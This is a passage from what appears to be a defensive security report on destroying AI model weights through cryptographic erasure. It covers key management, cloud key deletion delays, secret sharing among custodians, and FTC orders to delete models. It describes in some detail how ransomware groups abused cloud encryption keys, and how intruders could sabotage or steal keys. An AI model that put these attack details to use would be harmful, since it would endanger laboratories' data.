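Within months, Tim May objected to the scheme on the cypherpunks mailing list, a cryptography and privacy forum (*Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*, 1996). He argued that since keys are data, encrypting the backup "just transfers the problem from one set of data to another". He offered to bet that many internet providers would keep backups of the disk with the keys.

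May was right that encryption moves the problem from the weights to the key, but this helps. A laboratory can keep a 32-byte key in a few devices that log every use, which is easier than keeping track of a two-terabyte file that has passed through training machines, research servers and backup sites. His bet is harder to answer, because nearly every organisation backs up its servers automatically, and the server that holds the keys is an obvious one to include.

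Radia Perlman, then at Sun Microsystems, worked on the same problem. The abstract of *The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) lists places where supposedly deleted data may survive, including backup media and swap space, the part of a disk that a computer uses when its memory is full. In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, she describes key management as the hard part of the obvious solution, because someone has to keep the keys robustly for a while and then reliably destroy every copy. She proposes giving this job to a minimally trusted outside party, an "ephemerizer", which, like Boneh and Lipton's server, deletes keys on schedule.

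Her design offers three kinds of deletion. A file can have an expiry date from the start, which might suit a routine training checkpoint. A user can delete a single file on demand, as a laboratory would with a model that turned out to be dangerous. A whole class of files can also have its own key, so that destroying the key deletes them all. A laboratory could use a class key for everything derived from one model, such as compressed versions and versions that no longer refuse dangerous requests.

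### What the security agencies advise

NSA and its partners come close to recommending this design in their 2024 paper. They advise storing an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof location, along with its hash, and storing the hash values, the encryption keys or both in a secure vault or HSM. This is meant to prevent theft by stopping anyone from getting at the keys and the encrypted model in the same place, but a laboratory that follows the advice also separates the ciphertext from its key, as cryptographic erasure requires.

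The agencies list cryptographic keys among the things to delete irretrievably when a process ends, but they never mention that deleting the archive's key would also delete the archived model. They also write about releases, which are few, whereas a laboratory saves many checkpoints that it never releases. If the laboratory computes the hash from the ciphertext, staff can check that the locked copy is intact without unlocking the key.

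The same agencies, apart from Canada's, returned to the subject in May 2025 with NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which is mainly about training data. Before an organisation reuses or retires a working drive that has held AI data, the agencies say it should erase the drive by cryptographic erase, block erase (a command that wipes flash memory) or overwriting. They refer to NIST's guidelines for choosing among these methods. Their advice on secure deletion doesn't cover broken drives or explain how to destroy one model on a system that must keep running. The agencies also recommend append-only databases for ingested data where feasible, and concede that "there may be a need to delete older material", but don't explain how to delete it.

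### NIST's conditions for cryptographic erase

The July 2025 draft of the current revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) divides methods of erasing storage into three groups. "Clear" defeats simple recovery through the device's normal interface. "Purge" defeats state-of-the-art laboratory techniques but may leave the device reusable. "Destroy" defeats the same techniques and leaves the device unusable. The draft classes cryptographic erase as a purge technique, well above ordinary overwriting, if the organisation meets the conditions. It notes that cryptographic erase may be the only viable option for cloud storage.

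The first condition is that the data was never stored on the device unencrypted. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out cryptographic erase if someone turned on encryption after sensitive data had reached the device, unless the organisation sanitised the device in between. They also rule it out if nobody knows whether the device held unsanitised data before encryption. A laboratory that has been saving unencrypted checkpoints for a year can't make its old backups erasable this way by turning on encryption today.

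The second condition is that the encryption is strong at every step, starting with key generation. Without the key, reading the data takes only as much effort as guessing the key or breaking the cipher, whichever is easier. The table shows how long an attacker would need to try every key at a billion billion guesses per second.

| Unpredictable bits in the key | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
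|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4 nanoseconds |
| 56 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.07 seconds |
| 128 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 256 | 1 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

A 256-bit key still belongs in the top row if its random number generator started from a value with only 32 unpredictable bits. The generator can then produce only 4.3 billion different keys, and an attacker who knows the generator can try them all. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore ask about the source of randomness as well as the length of the key. The second row is the key length of DES, the standard cipher when Boneh and Lipton were writing. Because they expected tapes to last a long time, they suggested applying a stronger variant of DES twice, for a 224-bit key.

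The third condition is that the organisation sanitises all copies of the key. A copy backed up outside the device or deposited with a third party could later unlock the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard would trust cryptographic erase in that case only with high confidence about where and how the outside copies were kept. They have similar doubts about encryption software that leaves keys in the file system, and would combine cryptographic erase with another method unless the organisation is sure of every copy.

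The third condition matters a great deal for the design in this section, which deliberately keeps the key outside the storage. NIST's guidelines mostly concern self-encrypting drives, which hold their own keys and can erase them on command. Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version in September 2025, and NIST (2025) listed among its changes guidance on when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". Given that wording, a laboratory should document every copy of the key from the day the key is created.

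### How the erasure can fail

A failed cryptographic erasure looks just like a successful one. In both cases, the key is gone from the database, the ciphertext remains, and the restore job reports an error, so someone has to investigate to detect a failure.

The most likely problem is an unencrypted copy elsewhere. Training jobs often write checkpoints to fast temporary "scratch" disks, and a separate program encrypts and uploads them later. Destroying the key affects neither the scratch copy nor a model already loaded into the memory of the AI chips that run it. The clearest sign that a model is still loaded is that it still answers requests. This memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the laboratory should shut those machines down. A machine that crashed may also have saved its memory to disk, so staff should search every disk for files whose hashes match the unencrypted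 files and for unusually large, unexplained files.

Deleting a scratch copy may not be enough either. Flash drives have more storage than the user can access. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which 900 are accessible. The drive moves data around to spread the wear, so fragments of a checkpoint may remain in cells that the user can't overwrite. The laboratory can avoid this by also encrypting scratch drives and erasing their keys after each run.

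Another failure is a key that covers too many checkpoints. Many storage systems encrypt everything in a bucket or on a disk under one key. If 40 checkpoints share a key, the laboratory can destroy all of them or none, and in practice somebody will object and the dangerous one will survive. The laboratory can find this problem in advance by checking that it has at least as many data keys as checkpoints, apart from any checkpoints that share a class key on purpose.

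A third problem, which is easy to miss, is that many encryption tools store the wrapped data key at the start of the encrypted file to make restoring it easier. If that file goes into locked storage, the wrapped key is locked too. The laboratory can delete its own database entry, but anyone with access to the HSM can still take the wrapped key out of the backup and have it unwrapped. To test for this, staff can encrypt a worthless file, lock it for a day, delete its key from the database, and ask a colleague with HSM access to restore the file from the locked copy alone. If the restore works, deleting the database entry did not make the file unrecoverable.

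The solution is to destroy the master key, as Boneh and Lipton also propose. Suppose 40 data keys are wrapped under one master key and the laboratory wants to destroy one checkpoint. It generates a new master key, rewraps the other 39 data keys (1,248 bytes in all), tests that they still decrypt their checkpoints, and only then destroys the old master key. The wrapped keys in the locked files become useless, including the one for the checkpoint it wants to destroy. The work takes minutes, but a mistake could destroy the 39 checkpoints that the laboratory wanted to keep. Using a separate master key for each dangerous model avoids that risk.

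Keys also leak while in use. An HSM never releases the master key, but it has to release the data key because decrypting two terabytes inside the HSM would be far too slow. The data key is then in an ordinary server's memory. Programs may cache it to avoid requesting it again, and an engineer may paste it into a script. A job that can still open the checkpoint after the laboratory has deleted the key is one sign of a surviving copy. The HSM's log is a better guide because it lists every machine that has requested the key, and the laboratory should assume that each of them may have a copy.

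A drive's report of success can also be misleading. Chandramouli and Hibbard's example of a good vendor disclosure describes a drive with a defect where it stores a key. The drive tries to rewrite that location and reports success if the rest of the operation works. They advise buyers to find out how a drive handles such errors before relying on it.

### Ciphertext that stays for years

Weak wrapping of the data key gives no visible sign. A thief can copy the ciphertext and the wrapped key today and wait until somebody can break the wrapping. Encrypting the weights with AES-256 does not help if the laboratory has wrapped the data key under a short password or with a method that a future computer can break.

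The main worry is quantum computers. The best known quantum search in effect halves the number of bits in a symmetric key (one that both encrypts and decrypts), so a 256-bit key would become as strong as a 128-bit one is now. The table above still gives 11 trillion years for a key of that strength, and NSA and its partners describe AES-256 as "considered resistant to quantum computing threats". However, a large enough quantum computer could break older public-key methods such as RSA by working out the private key from the public one.

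Boneh and Lipton's key server, for example, wraps each day's master key under a public key, and the site writes the result on tape. The server then erases the private key. That would have been enough against any attacker in 1996, but someone with the tape, the public key and a large quantum computer could calculate the private key again, unwrap the master key and read the whole list of keys.

A laboratory can avoid this by wrapping data keys under 256-bit symmetric master keys inside an HSM, or with the newer quantum-resistant methods if it needs public keys. It should do so from the start, because rewrapping a key later has no effect on copies already taken. Keys in transit need the same protection, because an eavesdropper can record a connection now and decrypt it later.

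How long the encryption must remain unbroken depends on the model. A model's commercial value falls as newer models overtake it, perhaps within a year or two. A model that could help somebody build a weapon is dangerous for as long as that help is hard to get elsewhere, and nobody can predict how long that will be. A one-year lock on the ciphertext is therefore sensible for a valuable but harmless model. For a dangerous one, the laboratory should keep the lock closer to 22 days, so that it can also delete the ciphertext soon after destroying the key.

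### Physical destruction and state attackers

Some authorities still require physical destruction of the devices that held the most sensitive data. NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems without special approval, and Chandramouli and Hibbard refer to a separate NSA manual on sanitising and destroying storage devices. One reason to destroy the hardware is that it requires less trust than cryptographic erase, which relies on the vendor having implemented it properly, the key having been generated randomly, no copy of the key surviving, and the cipher staying secure for decades. A drive may also leave some areas unencrypted, such as its logs, and a broken drive may not respond to an erase command. Losing a few thousand dollars' worth of drives is a small expense for a government that has to keep secrets for 50 years.

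Physically destroying the drives does not affect ciphertext that a spy has already copied. Only destroying the key can make that copy unreadable. Plaintext forgotten on a drive remains readable after the key is destroyed, so that drive must be erased or destroyed. A laboratory that fears state attackers needs both methods, and should destroy the key first because that takes minutes.

A laboratory should plan on the assumption that a state already has the ciphertext. Destroying the key then makes the weights unrecoverable only if the state has never obtained a copy of the key. Every restore is another chance to steal it, so the laboratory should decrypt a dangerous checkpoint rarely, and only on a few isolated machines whose disks it is prepared to destroy. It should also store such checkpoints on hardware it owns, so that it can destroy those disks too.

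After destroying the key, the laboratory should keep guarding the ciphertext until the lock expires, then erase it and destroy the drives. If the HSM's log shows that a machine the laboratory can't account for ever requested the key, the laboratory should assume that the model still exists somewhere.

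## Keeping the key safe from attackers but destructible by its owner

If a laboratory can destroy a checkpoint by erasing a 32-byte key, so can an intruder. Even if the ciphertext is under a compliance lock for another year, it is useless once an intruder deletes the only copy of the key. If the laboratory instead backs up the key in locked storage, neither the intruder nor the laboratory can destroy it until the lock expires. If the key is locked for 90 days, the laboratory has to wait as long to destroy the checkpoint as if it had locked the unencrypted weights for 90 days.

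The conflict has therefore moved to the key, much as Tim May objected, but a key is small enough to divide among several people.

### Ransomware that works through encryption keys

Criminals already use cloud encryption keys to hold data for ransom. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes a group, which the security company named Codefinger, that used S3's own encryption to lock customers out of their data. S3 lets customers supply a key with each request. AWS encrypts or decrypts the file with that key but doesn't store it.

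Codefinger used stolen or publicly exposed logins that had permission to read and write files. It encrypted the victims' files with a key that only it held, marked them for deletion within seven days, and left a ransom note. AWS's logs recorded a fingerprint of the key, but nobody can rebuild the key from that. Halcyon knew of two victims and found no way to recover the data without the attackers' key. Halcyon sells ransomware protection, so it benefits from alarm, but AWS confirmed the pattern. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* (2025) reported a rise in such encryption by people with valid customer logins. Neither company found a flaw in S3.

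A locked checkpoint would have survived this, because S3 would have saved the attackers' version next to the locked one. *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), an alert from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, notes that victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which Object Lock requires.

AWS added automatic defences that it said had already stopped a high percentage of attempts. It also advised customers to use short-lived logins, keep a second copy of critical data, watch for unusual activity and block the option if they didn't need it. It conceded that it could not "reliably distinguish valid usage from malicious use", because the attackers' logins were genuine.

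In April 2026, AWS turned the option off by default for new buckets in nearly all regions. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, it did the same for existing buckets, but only in accounts that had no files encrypted this way, so a laboratory with even one such file in an old account should check all the account's buckets. AWS's *Advanced notice* says the change was meant to simplify customers' choice of encryption and doesn't mention Codefinger. Where the option is off, an intruder now also needs permission to change the bucket's encryption settings, which an ordinary backup login doesn't need.

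Storm-0501 tried to make Azure data unreadable by deleting its own key. Soft delete limited the damage, according to *Storm-0501 deploys cloud-based ransomware*, a summary of the attack by the security company Wiz. The group owned the victim's subscriptions, and a subscription owner can normally erase a deleted key immediately. But Microsoft says that most Azure services that use vault keys, including storage, require purge protection, which prevents early erasure, so the group probably could not have used its keys on the storage without it.

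### Deletion delays in cloud key services

The delay that helped Storm-0501's victim also applies to a laboratory that wants to destroy its own key. The main cloud providers' key services, which hold master keys for customers, all delay deletion by default.

| Service | Shortest delay | Default delay | When the customer sets it | Who can skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 days | 30 days | When requesting deletion | Nobody |
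| Google Cloud KMS | 24 hours, or none for import-only keys | 30 days | When creating the key | Nobody |
| Azure Key Vault, purge protection on | 7 days | 90 days | When creating the vault | Nobody |
| Azure Key Vault, purge protection off | 7 days | 90 days | When creating the vault | Users with permission to purge |

The Google figures come from Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* and *Key version states*. Purge protection in Azure is off unless the customer or a connected service requires it. Microsoft says that once it is on, nobody can override it, including Microsoft.

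All three default delays are longer than the 22-day lock calculated earlier. A laboratory that relied on deleting a cloud master key with the default settings would therefore get rid of the ciphertext before the key, because the lock would expire first.

The key stops working as soon as the deletion request takes effect, so a thief who has only the ciphertext gains nothing from the delay. But the model isn't destroyed until the delay ends, because anyone with permission to cancel the deletion can bring the key back before then. That may include an intruder with an administrator's login or an employee who disagrees with the decision.

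Destruction can take longer than the table shows. AWS may take up to 24 hours more than the scheduled period. If a laboratory has replicated a key to other regions, it must delete the replicas first, and the waiting period for the original starts only when the last replica is gone, so the process takes at least 14 days. Google Cloud says that key material can remain in its systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled time, although the customer can't recover it. Even with the shortest ordinary delay, a laboratory can't be sure that Google has erased all of it until day 46.

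Some copies are outside the service's reach altogether:

- **Data keys in use.** Scheduling a master key for deletion may not immediately affect data keys that servers have already unwrapped, according to AWS.
- **HSM backups.** AWS lets customers keep master keys in their own cluster of HSMs. Deleting a key doesn't remove it from the cluster's backups, and the customer has to find and delete every backup that might contain it.
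- **Keys held elsewhere.** If the key is in a system outside AWS, deleting its entry in AWS leaves the outside key intact. In Google Cloud, this depends on how the customer set up the connection.

The delay protects against sabotage only if somebody notices the scheduled deletion in time. When an intruder schedules the key of a live system for deletion, the system fails and staff investigate. A backup key may go unused for months, so there is no failure to alert them. An intruder who chooses AWS's seven-day minimum needs to stay unnoticed for at most eight days, and the median intrusion in Mandiant's cases lasted 14. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a policy the laboratory can use to enforce a longer minimum. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes an equivalent that sets a minimum for new keys across a whole organisation. AWS also logs each deletion request, and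 the laboratory should send an alert from that log to someone's phone.

A laboratory can avoid the delay by deleting the wrapped data key from its own database instead of deleting the master key. This takes seconds, but an intruder who reaches the database can do it just as quickly, and the provider's delay does not prevent this. Backing up the database protects against such an intruder but makes the wrapped key harder for the laboratory to destroy.

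Importing a key offers a better compromise. The laboratory generates a master key on its own equipment, keeps the original, and imports a copy to Google Cloud as an import-only key with no deletion delay. If an intruder deletes the copy, the laboratory imports it again. To destroy the model, the laboratory deletes the copy and then the original. (Google's 45 days still apply to traces of the copy.)

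This works less well in AWS. Deleting only the imported key material is reversible there, but deleting the whole entry for a symmetric key is permanent, even if the customer still has the original. AWS binds each ciphertext to the entry that encrypted it, so a new entry with identical key material can't decrypt it. A laboratory that wants the original as a backup in AWS should therefore also wrap each data key directly under the original, outside AWS's service.

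Both versions leave the laboratory with an original key to look after, and the cloud service can't protect that for it.

### RAND's irrecoverable keys

One option is to keep no spare key. RAND's irrecoverable key policy requires this for every key that encrypts the weights or gives access to them.

The policy removes a route that thieves often use. A recovery service has to give keys to people who can't prove their identity in the usual way, so an impostor can request one too. RAND also warns that access granted for administrative or compliance purposes is especially vulnerable to credential theft. The policy helps with destruction too, because an owner who has never made a spare key doesn't have to find and destroy one.

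Under this policy, a single broken device, forgotten password or act of sabotage can destroy the model. The loss is small if a checkpoint from a few days earlier survives under another key, and severe if no checkpoint survives.

A rough calculation shows when a recovery route is worth having. Suppose the route reduces the chance of permanently losing the key by two percentage points but raises the chance of theft by 0.2 points. If retraining costs $78 million, the figure reported for GPT-4, the route saves an expected $1.56 million. It is worth having if a theft would cause less than $780 million in harm, because 0.2% of that is also $1.56 million. Theft of an ordinary commercial model would probably cause less harm than that, but theft of a model that could help somebody cause mass casualties would cause far more, so RAND's policy is the better choice for that model.

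The two percentages are invented, and the real ones depend on the attacker. A criminal group might steal a key to sell the model. A state that expects to lose a race might prefer to destroy its rival's key, and would gain most if the rival had a policy of keeping no spare. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on whether a laboratory fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage. A laboratory should use the same distinction to decide whether to keep a spare key.

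A laboratory that follows the policy can still reduce the risk by encrypting two copies of the checkpoint separately, under unrelated keys at two sites. A saboteur must then destroy both keys, but so must the owner, and a thief needs to steal only one. Each additional whole key makes sabotage harder and theft easier.

### Dividing a key by secret sharing

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them rebuild it, while k − 1 of them contain no information about it.

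Simply cutting the key into pieces doesn't achieve this. If five people each hold a fifth of a 256-bit key, a thief with four pieces has to guess only about 51 bits. At the billion billion guesses per second assumed earlier, that takes a few thousandths of a second.

Shamir's method relies on a fact from school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1. The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0. The laboratory chooses the rest of the curve at random and gives each custodian one point on it:

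**f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)**

Here, s is the secret, the a's are random numbers, and p is a prime larger than any possible secret. "Mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p.

For example, if the secret s is 7, p is 11 and the threshold is two, the curve is a straight line. With a random slope of 3, custodians 1 to 5 receive the values 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. If custodians 1 and 3 meet, they can see that the value goes from 10 to 5 in two steps, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 when counting in remainders of 11. The slope is therefore half of 6, or 3, and subtracting it from custodian 1's value of 10 gives the secret, 7.

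Custodian 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so no amount of computing power can narrow down the secret from this share alone. The same is true for a real 256-bit key, whose shares are each about 32 bytes, the same size as the key.

An attacker needs k shares to steal the key, and anyone who wants to make it unrecoverable has to destroy n − k + 1 of them, so that only k − 1 remain. If the laboratory raises the threshold by one to hinder thieves, a saboteur has one share fewer to destroy.

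Suppose a key exists only as five shares, each held by a different custodian. An attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each custodian, which means being able to read or destroy that person's share. In an emergency, the laboratory has a 90% chance of reaching each custodian, who then destroys the share. All these chances are independent.

| Threshold | Shares needed to steal the key | Shares to destroy to erase it | Chance of theft | Chance of hostile destruction | Chance that emergency erasure works |
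|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 99.95% |

The 0.86% is the chance that an attacker compromises three, four or all five custodians. Adding the chances of those three cases gives (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856. The attacker also needs the ciphertext, so the chance of the model being stolen is lower.

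The table suggests a threshold of 2 of 5 for a model that is expensive to lose but harmless if stolen. It suggests 4 of 5 for a model that would be dangerous if stolen, provided the laboratory can accept an 8.1% chance of sabotage, as it can if it has another way to rebuild the model. If loss and theft would both be serious, 3 of 5 is the natural choice.

Adding custodians makes the key safer from attackers and emergency erasure more reliable. With nine custodians, any five of whom can rebuild the key, the chances of theft and of hostile destruction both fall to 0.09%, and emergency erasure works 99.9% of the time. But the laboratory then has to vet nine people and track nine shares.

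### Presence, delay and separate sites

An owner and a saboteur must erase the same number of shares to destroy the key. The table shows different results for them only because it assumes that the laboratory reaches a custodian nine times out of ten and an attacker succeeds one time in ten.

A forged order can give an attacker the same chance of destroying the key as the owner. Suppose the custodians have agreed to destroy their shares when the chief executive sends an emergency message. An attacker who captures the chief executive's account can send that message without compromising any custodian. If each custodian has a 90% chance of receiving it, a key with a 3-of-5 threshold is destroyed with 99.1% probability. Changing the number of shares doesn't solve this, so the laboratory needs a test that the owner can pass and the attacker probably can't.

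An attacker relying on stolen logins can't appear in person, so a laboratory could require custodians to see two known colleagues face to face before acting on an order. RAND's highest security level has a similar rule, which forbids anyone, including authorised staff, from interacting with the protected system unless other trusted staff are present. Restoring a checkpoint is rarely urgent, so custodians can always meet to do it. Destroying the key doesn't require all the custodians to meet, because each can destroy a share wherever it is kept.

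**Delay.** At the level below, RAND calls for at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that handles the weights. This gives other people time to notice and block a change that an attacker with control of several employees' devices could otherwise push through overnight. The same rule could apply to an order to destroy a key, but 24 hours is too long during an armed attack.

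The laboratory can combine the two by accepting in-person orders immediately and holding remote orders for a day while alerting every custodian. An online attacker can then send only a delayed order, which any custodian can block. The owner can still erase the key within an hour or two by sending trusted people to three custodians, if the custodians live nearby.

The shares should be kept at separate sites, because a fire can destroy every share in a building and a burglary or armed raid can take them all. No site should hold enough shares to rebuild the key, or so many that losing them would make it unrecoverable. If any k of the n shares can rebuild the key, the limit per site is the smaller of k − 1 and n − k. For 3 of 5, that is two shares, so three sites can hold two, two and one. For 2 of 5 or 4 of 5, the limit is one share, which requires five sites. This also makes 3 of 5 the cheapest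 to house.

A raid still makes emergency erasure harder. If raiders seize a site with two shares of a 3-of-5 key, they need only one more. To be sure they never get it, the laboratory has to destroy all three remaining shares, which lowers its chance of reaching enough custodians from 99% to 73%. It should start calling them as soon as it loses contact with the site.

### Testing the assumptions

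A 10% chance of success per custodian may be reasonable for amateurs, but it looks too low for better-equipped attackers. RAND asked experts how likely various attackers would be to succeed with each method against an arbitrary target. For both bribery and extortion, they gave the two weakest groups at most a 20% chance, cybercrime syndicates 60% to 80%, and the most capable states more than 80%. These estimates are for an organisation, where attackers can try many employees, so the chance for one named custodian should be lower.

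If an attacker had a 70% chance of compromising each custodian, they would steal a 3-of-5 key with 84% probability. Giving the whole key to one custodian would be safer, with a 70% chance of theft. A majority threshold such as 3 of 5 helps only if each custodian is more likely than not to resist the attacker, so choosing and protecting the custodians matters more than the exact threshold. RAND recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support at its highest security level for people who handle sensitive material, partly to make extortion harder.

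**Independence.** Like the approvers discussed earlier, custodians may share a weakness. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one break-in compromises all five, and the earlier figures otherwise hold. If 3 of the 5 shares are needed, the chance of theft rises from 0.86% to 2.8%. If 4 are needed, it rises from 0.05% to 2.0%, about 44 times higher. Most of the risk then comes from the shared weakness, and adding custodians hardly reduces it. Keeping shares on paper or smart cards, in safes that no network controls, avoids the most obvious shared weakness, a common network. Using custodians from outside the laboratory, such as a law firm or a bank, would reduce the shared risk further, but the laboratory would then depend on how quickly they respond.

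**Copied shares.** Custodians who worry about losing their shares may photograph them. RAND cites survey figures showing that 57% of employees write ordinary passwords on sticky notes and 49% save them in unencrypted documents. Custodians of a model's key should be more careful, but if one in five has kept a copy, the chance of eliminating each share falls from 90% to 72%. Emergency erasure of a 3-of-5 key then works 86% of the time instead of 99.1%. The laboratory won't know whether copies remain, because even custodians who kept one will report that they have destroyed their shares.

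Smart cards that don't let their holders read the shares make copying harder. Staff turnover creates a similar problem to copying. When a custodian leaves, the laboratory can draw a new random curve through the same secret and issue new shares, but the old shares still work with each other, so three former custodians who each kept one can rebuild the key. The laboratory therefore has to collect and destroy the old shares every time it issues new ones.

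**Restoring a checkpoint should leave no copy of the key behind.** During a restore, custodians combine their shares, which puts the whole key in one computer's memory for a while, where attackers know how to look. RAND notes that the NotPetya malware took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to reach others. If each restore has a 1% chance of leaving a copy of the key somewhere, the chance of at least one leftover copy after 12 restores is 11%, compared with a 0.9% chance that too few custodians answer the phone.

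The laboratory can't repair a key leak by re-encrypting the checkpoint under a new key, because the old ciphertext stays in storage until the lock expires and the leaked key still opens it. This is another reason to restore rarely and only on isolated machines.

The same problem arises if a working copy of the key stays in an HSM while the shares serve as a backup. A thief can then use either, although a saboteur has to destroy both. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of taking control of the HSM, the chance of hostile destruction with a 3-of-5 scheme falls from 0.86% to 0.04%, while the chance of theft rises to 5.8%. This trade-off is worthwhile for a model in daily use that would do little harm if stolen. For a dangerous model kept only as a backup, the laboratory should erase the HSM's copy once the shares have passed a test restore.

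## Deletion orders, preservation orders and locked copies

A laboratory can decide when to destroy a model, but a regulator or court can order it to delete the model by a certain date or forbid it to do so. A retention lock can stop the laboratory from obeying a deletion order, and destroying an encryption key can violate a preservation order.

### Models that US companies agreed to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models along with the data used to build them. Lawyers call this model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, over data illegally collected from Facebook users. The company had to delete any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

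Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever, settled with the FTC in January 2021. The deletion requirements in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* cover users' photos, face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) and any models or algorithms developed with them. The weight-loss company WW also settled over Kurbo, its app for children, and a court approved the settlement order in March 2022, according to the FTC (2022). The law firm Wilson Sonsini described it as the first case under the US children's online privacy law to require the deletion of models. The deadline for models was 90 days, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

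The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images it had used for facial recognition and anything built from them, and to tell other companies that had received the material to do the same.

| Company | What it had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Delete photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
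| Everalbum | Delete face embeddings made without consent, and all affected models and algorithms | 90 days |
| WW | Delete children's data, unless a parent consented | 30 days |
| WW | Delete all affected models and algorithms | 90 days |
| Rite Aid | Delete photos, videos, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | 45 days |
| Rite Aid | Instruct third parties to delete their copies and demand written confirmation | 60 days |

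All three companies also had to confirm the deletion of their models in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The orders apply to models built even "in part" from the data, so on a plain reading a few unlawful photos among millions are enough to require deletion. An AI laboratory would also have to delete compressed copies, later versions trained from the same weights, and every checkpoint saved after the data entered training. It could keep a checkpoint from before that point, and might then avoid starting again, but it would need records of which data had been used by then. Most runs probably have no such checkpoint, because engineers usually shuffle the training data.

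Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders. Everalbum and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and both gave up the right to challenge their orders in court. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that in settlements, the FTC can often obtain remedies that a judge might not grant. They expected it to keep seeking model deletion until a court ruled that this exceeded its authority.

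### Newer cases

The FTC has recently been less keen on ordering deletion. On 30 March 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial-recognition models. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that neither this settlement nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required anyone to delete data. On the day of the OkCupid announcement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people see data and algorithm deletion as "the more extreme measures", but that all options were still available.

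Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid user data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), and it said that 3 million photos and the models trained on them were gone. The FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes. Clarifai had received the photos twelve years earlier, and a company in that position has to check twelve years of backups before it can honestly make such a statement.

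Laboratories may still be ordered to delete models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes both private litigants and public enforcers increasingly asking for model deletion, and *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* traces the remedy's spread beyond cases of unlawfully collected data. The older orders also remain in force, and Everalbum's lasts at least 20 years, so an overlooked tape could still put the company in breach in the late 2030s.

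### Deadlines against locks

These settlements have set only two deadlines for models, 45 and 90 days, so the table compares those deadlines with the locks and delays described earlier. It assumes that the laboratory does nothing until the deadline period starts.

| Lock or delay | 45-day deadline | 90-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 22-day lock, renewed daily | Met if renewals stop by day 23 | Met if renewals stop by day 68 |
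| Fixed 90-day lock | Missed for copies locked in the previous 45 days | Met, but with nothing to spare for a copy locked that day |
| Fixed one-year lock | Missed for copies locked in the previous 320 days | Missed for copies locked in the previous 275 days |
| Closing the AWS account | Missed | Met at best on the last day |
| Deleting an AWS master key, default wait | Met if requested by day 14 | Met if requested by day 59 |
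| Deleting a Google Cloud master key, default wait | Missed, counting the 45 days that traces may remain | Met if requested by day 15 |

A laboratory that settles usually has more time than this because it sees the terms before they take effect. Rite Aid's chief executive signed on 13 December 2023, and the judge signed 72 days later. A copy locked for a fixed 90 days when the chief executive signed would have had 18 days left when the judge did. But Everalbum agreed to comply from the day it signed, before the order was final.

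A lock that the laboratory chose for itself probably doesn't excuse a missed deadline. Everalbum and Rite Aid had to delete "unless prohibited by law", and a compliance lock is a product setting, not a legal prohibition. Everalbum's order lets the company keep material that a law, court or government agency requires it to keep, if it describes the material and names the obligation. The order has no matching exception for material that a storage system prevents the company from deleting. Everalbum also accepted that it could face civil penalties for each violation.

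If the locked copy isn't encrypted, the laboratory has few good options. It can cut off all access and tell the regulator the date the lock expires, or close the account if that would delete the copy sooner. If the copy is on the laboratory's own hardware, it can destroy the disks. It should not swear that the model is gone while the copy still exists.

### Whether destroying the key counts as deletion

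The laboratory is in a better position if the copy is encrypted, but the FTC's orders don't settle how strong that position is. The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders together define more than a dozen terms, such as "biometric information", but not "delete" or "destroy", and their deletion clauses don't mention backups, encryption or keys.

The argument for accepting key destruction is that it has the effect the FTC wanted. According to Wilf-Townsend, proponents of model deletion say it provides stronger deterrence and better control of continuing harm. A company that has destroyed every copy of the key can't use the model again, just as if it had wiped the disks. NIST's guidelines treat cryptographic erasure as a strong method when the organisation meets their conditions, which would also help a company argue that it had acted reasonably.

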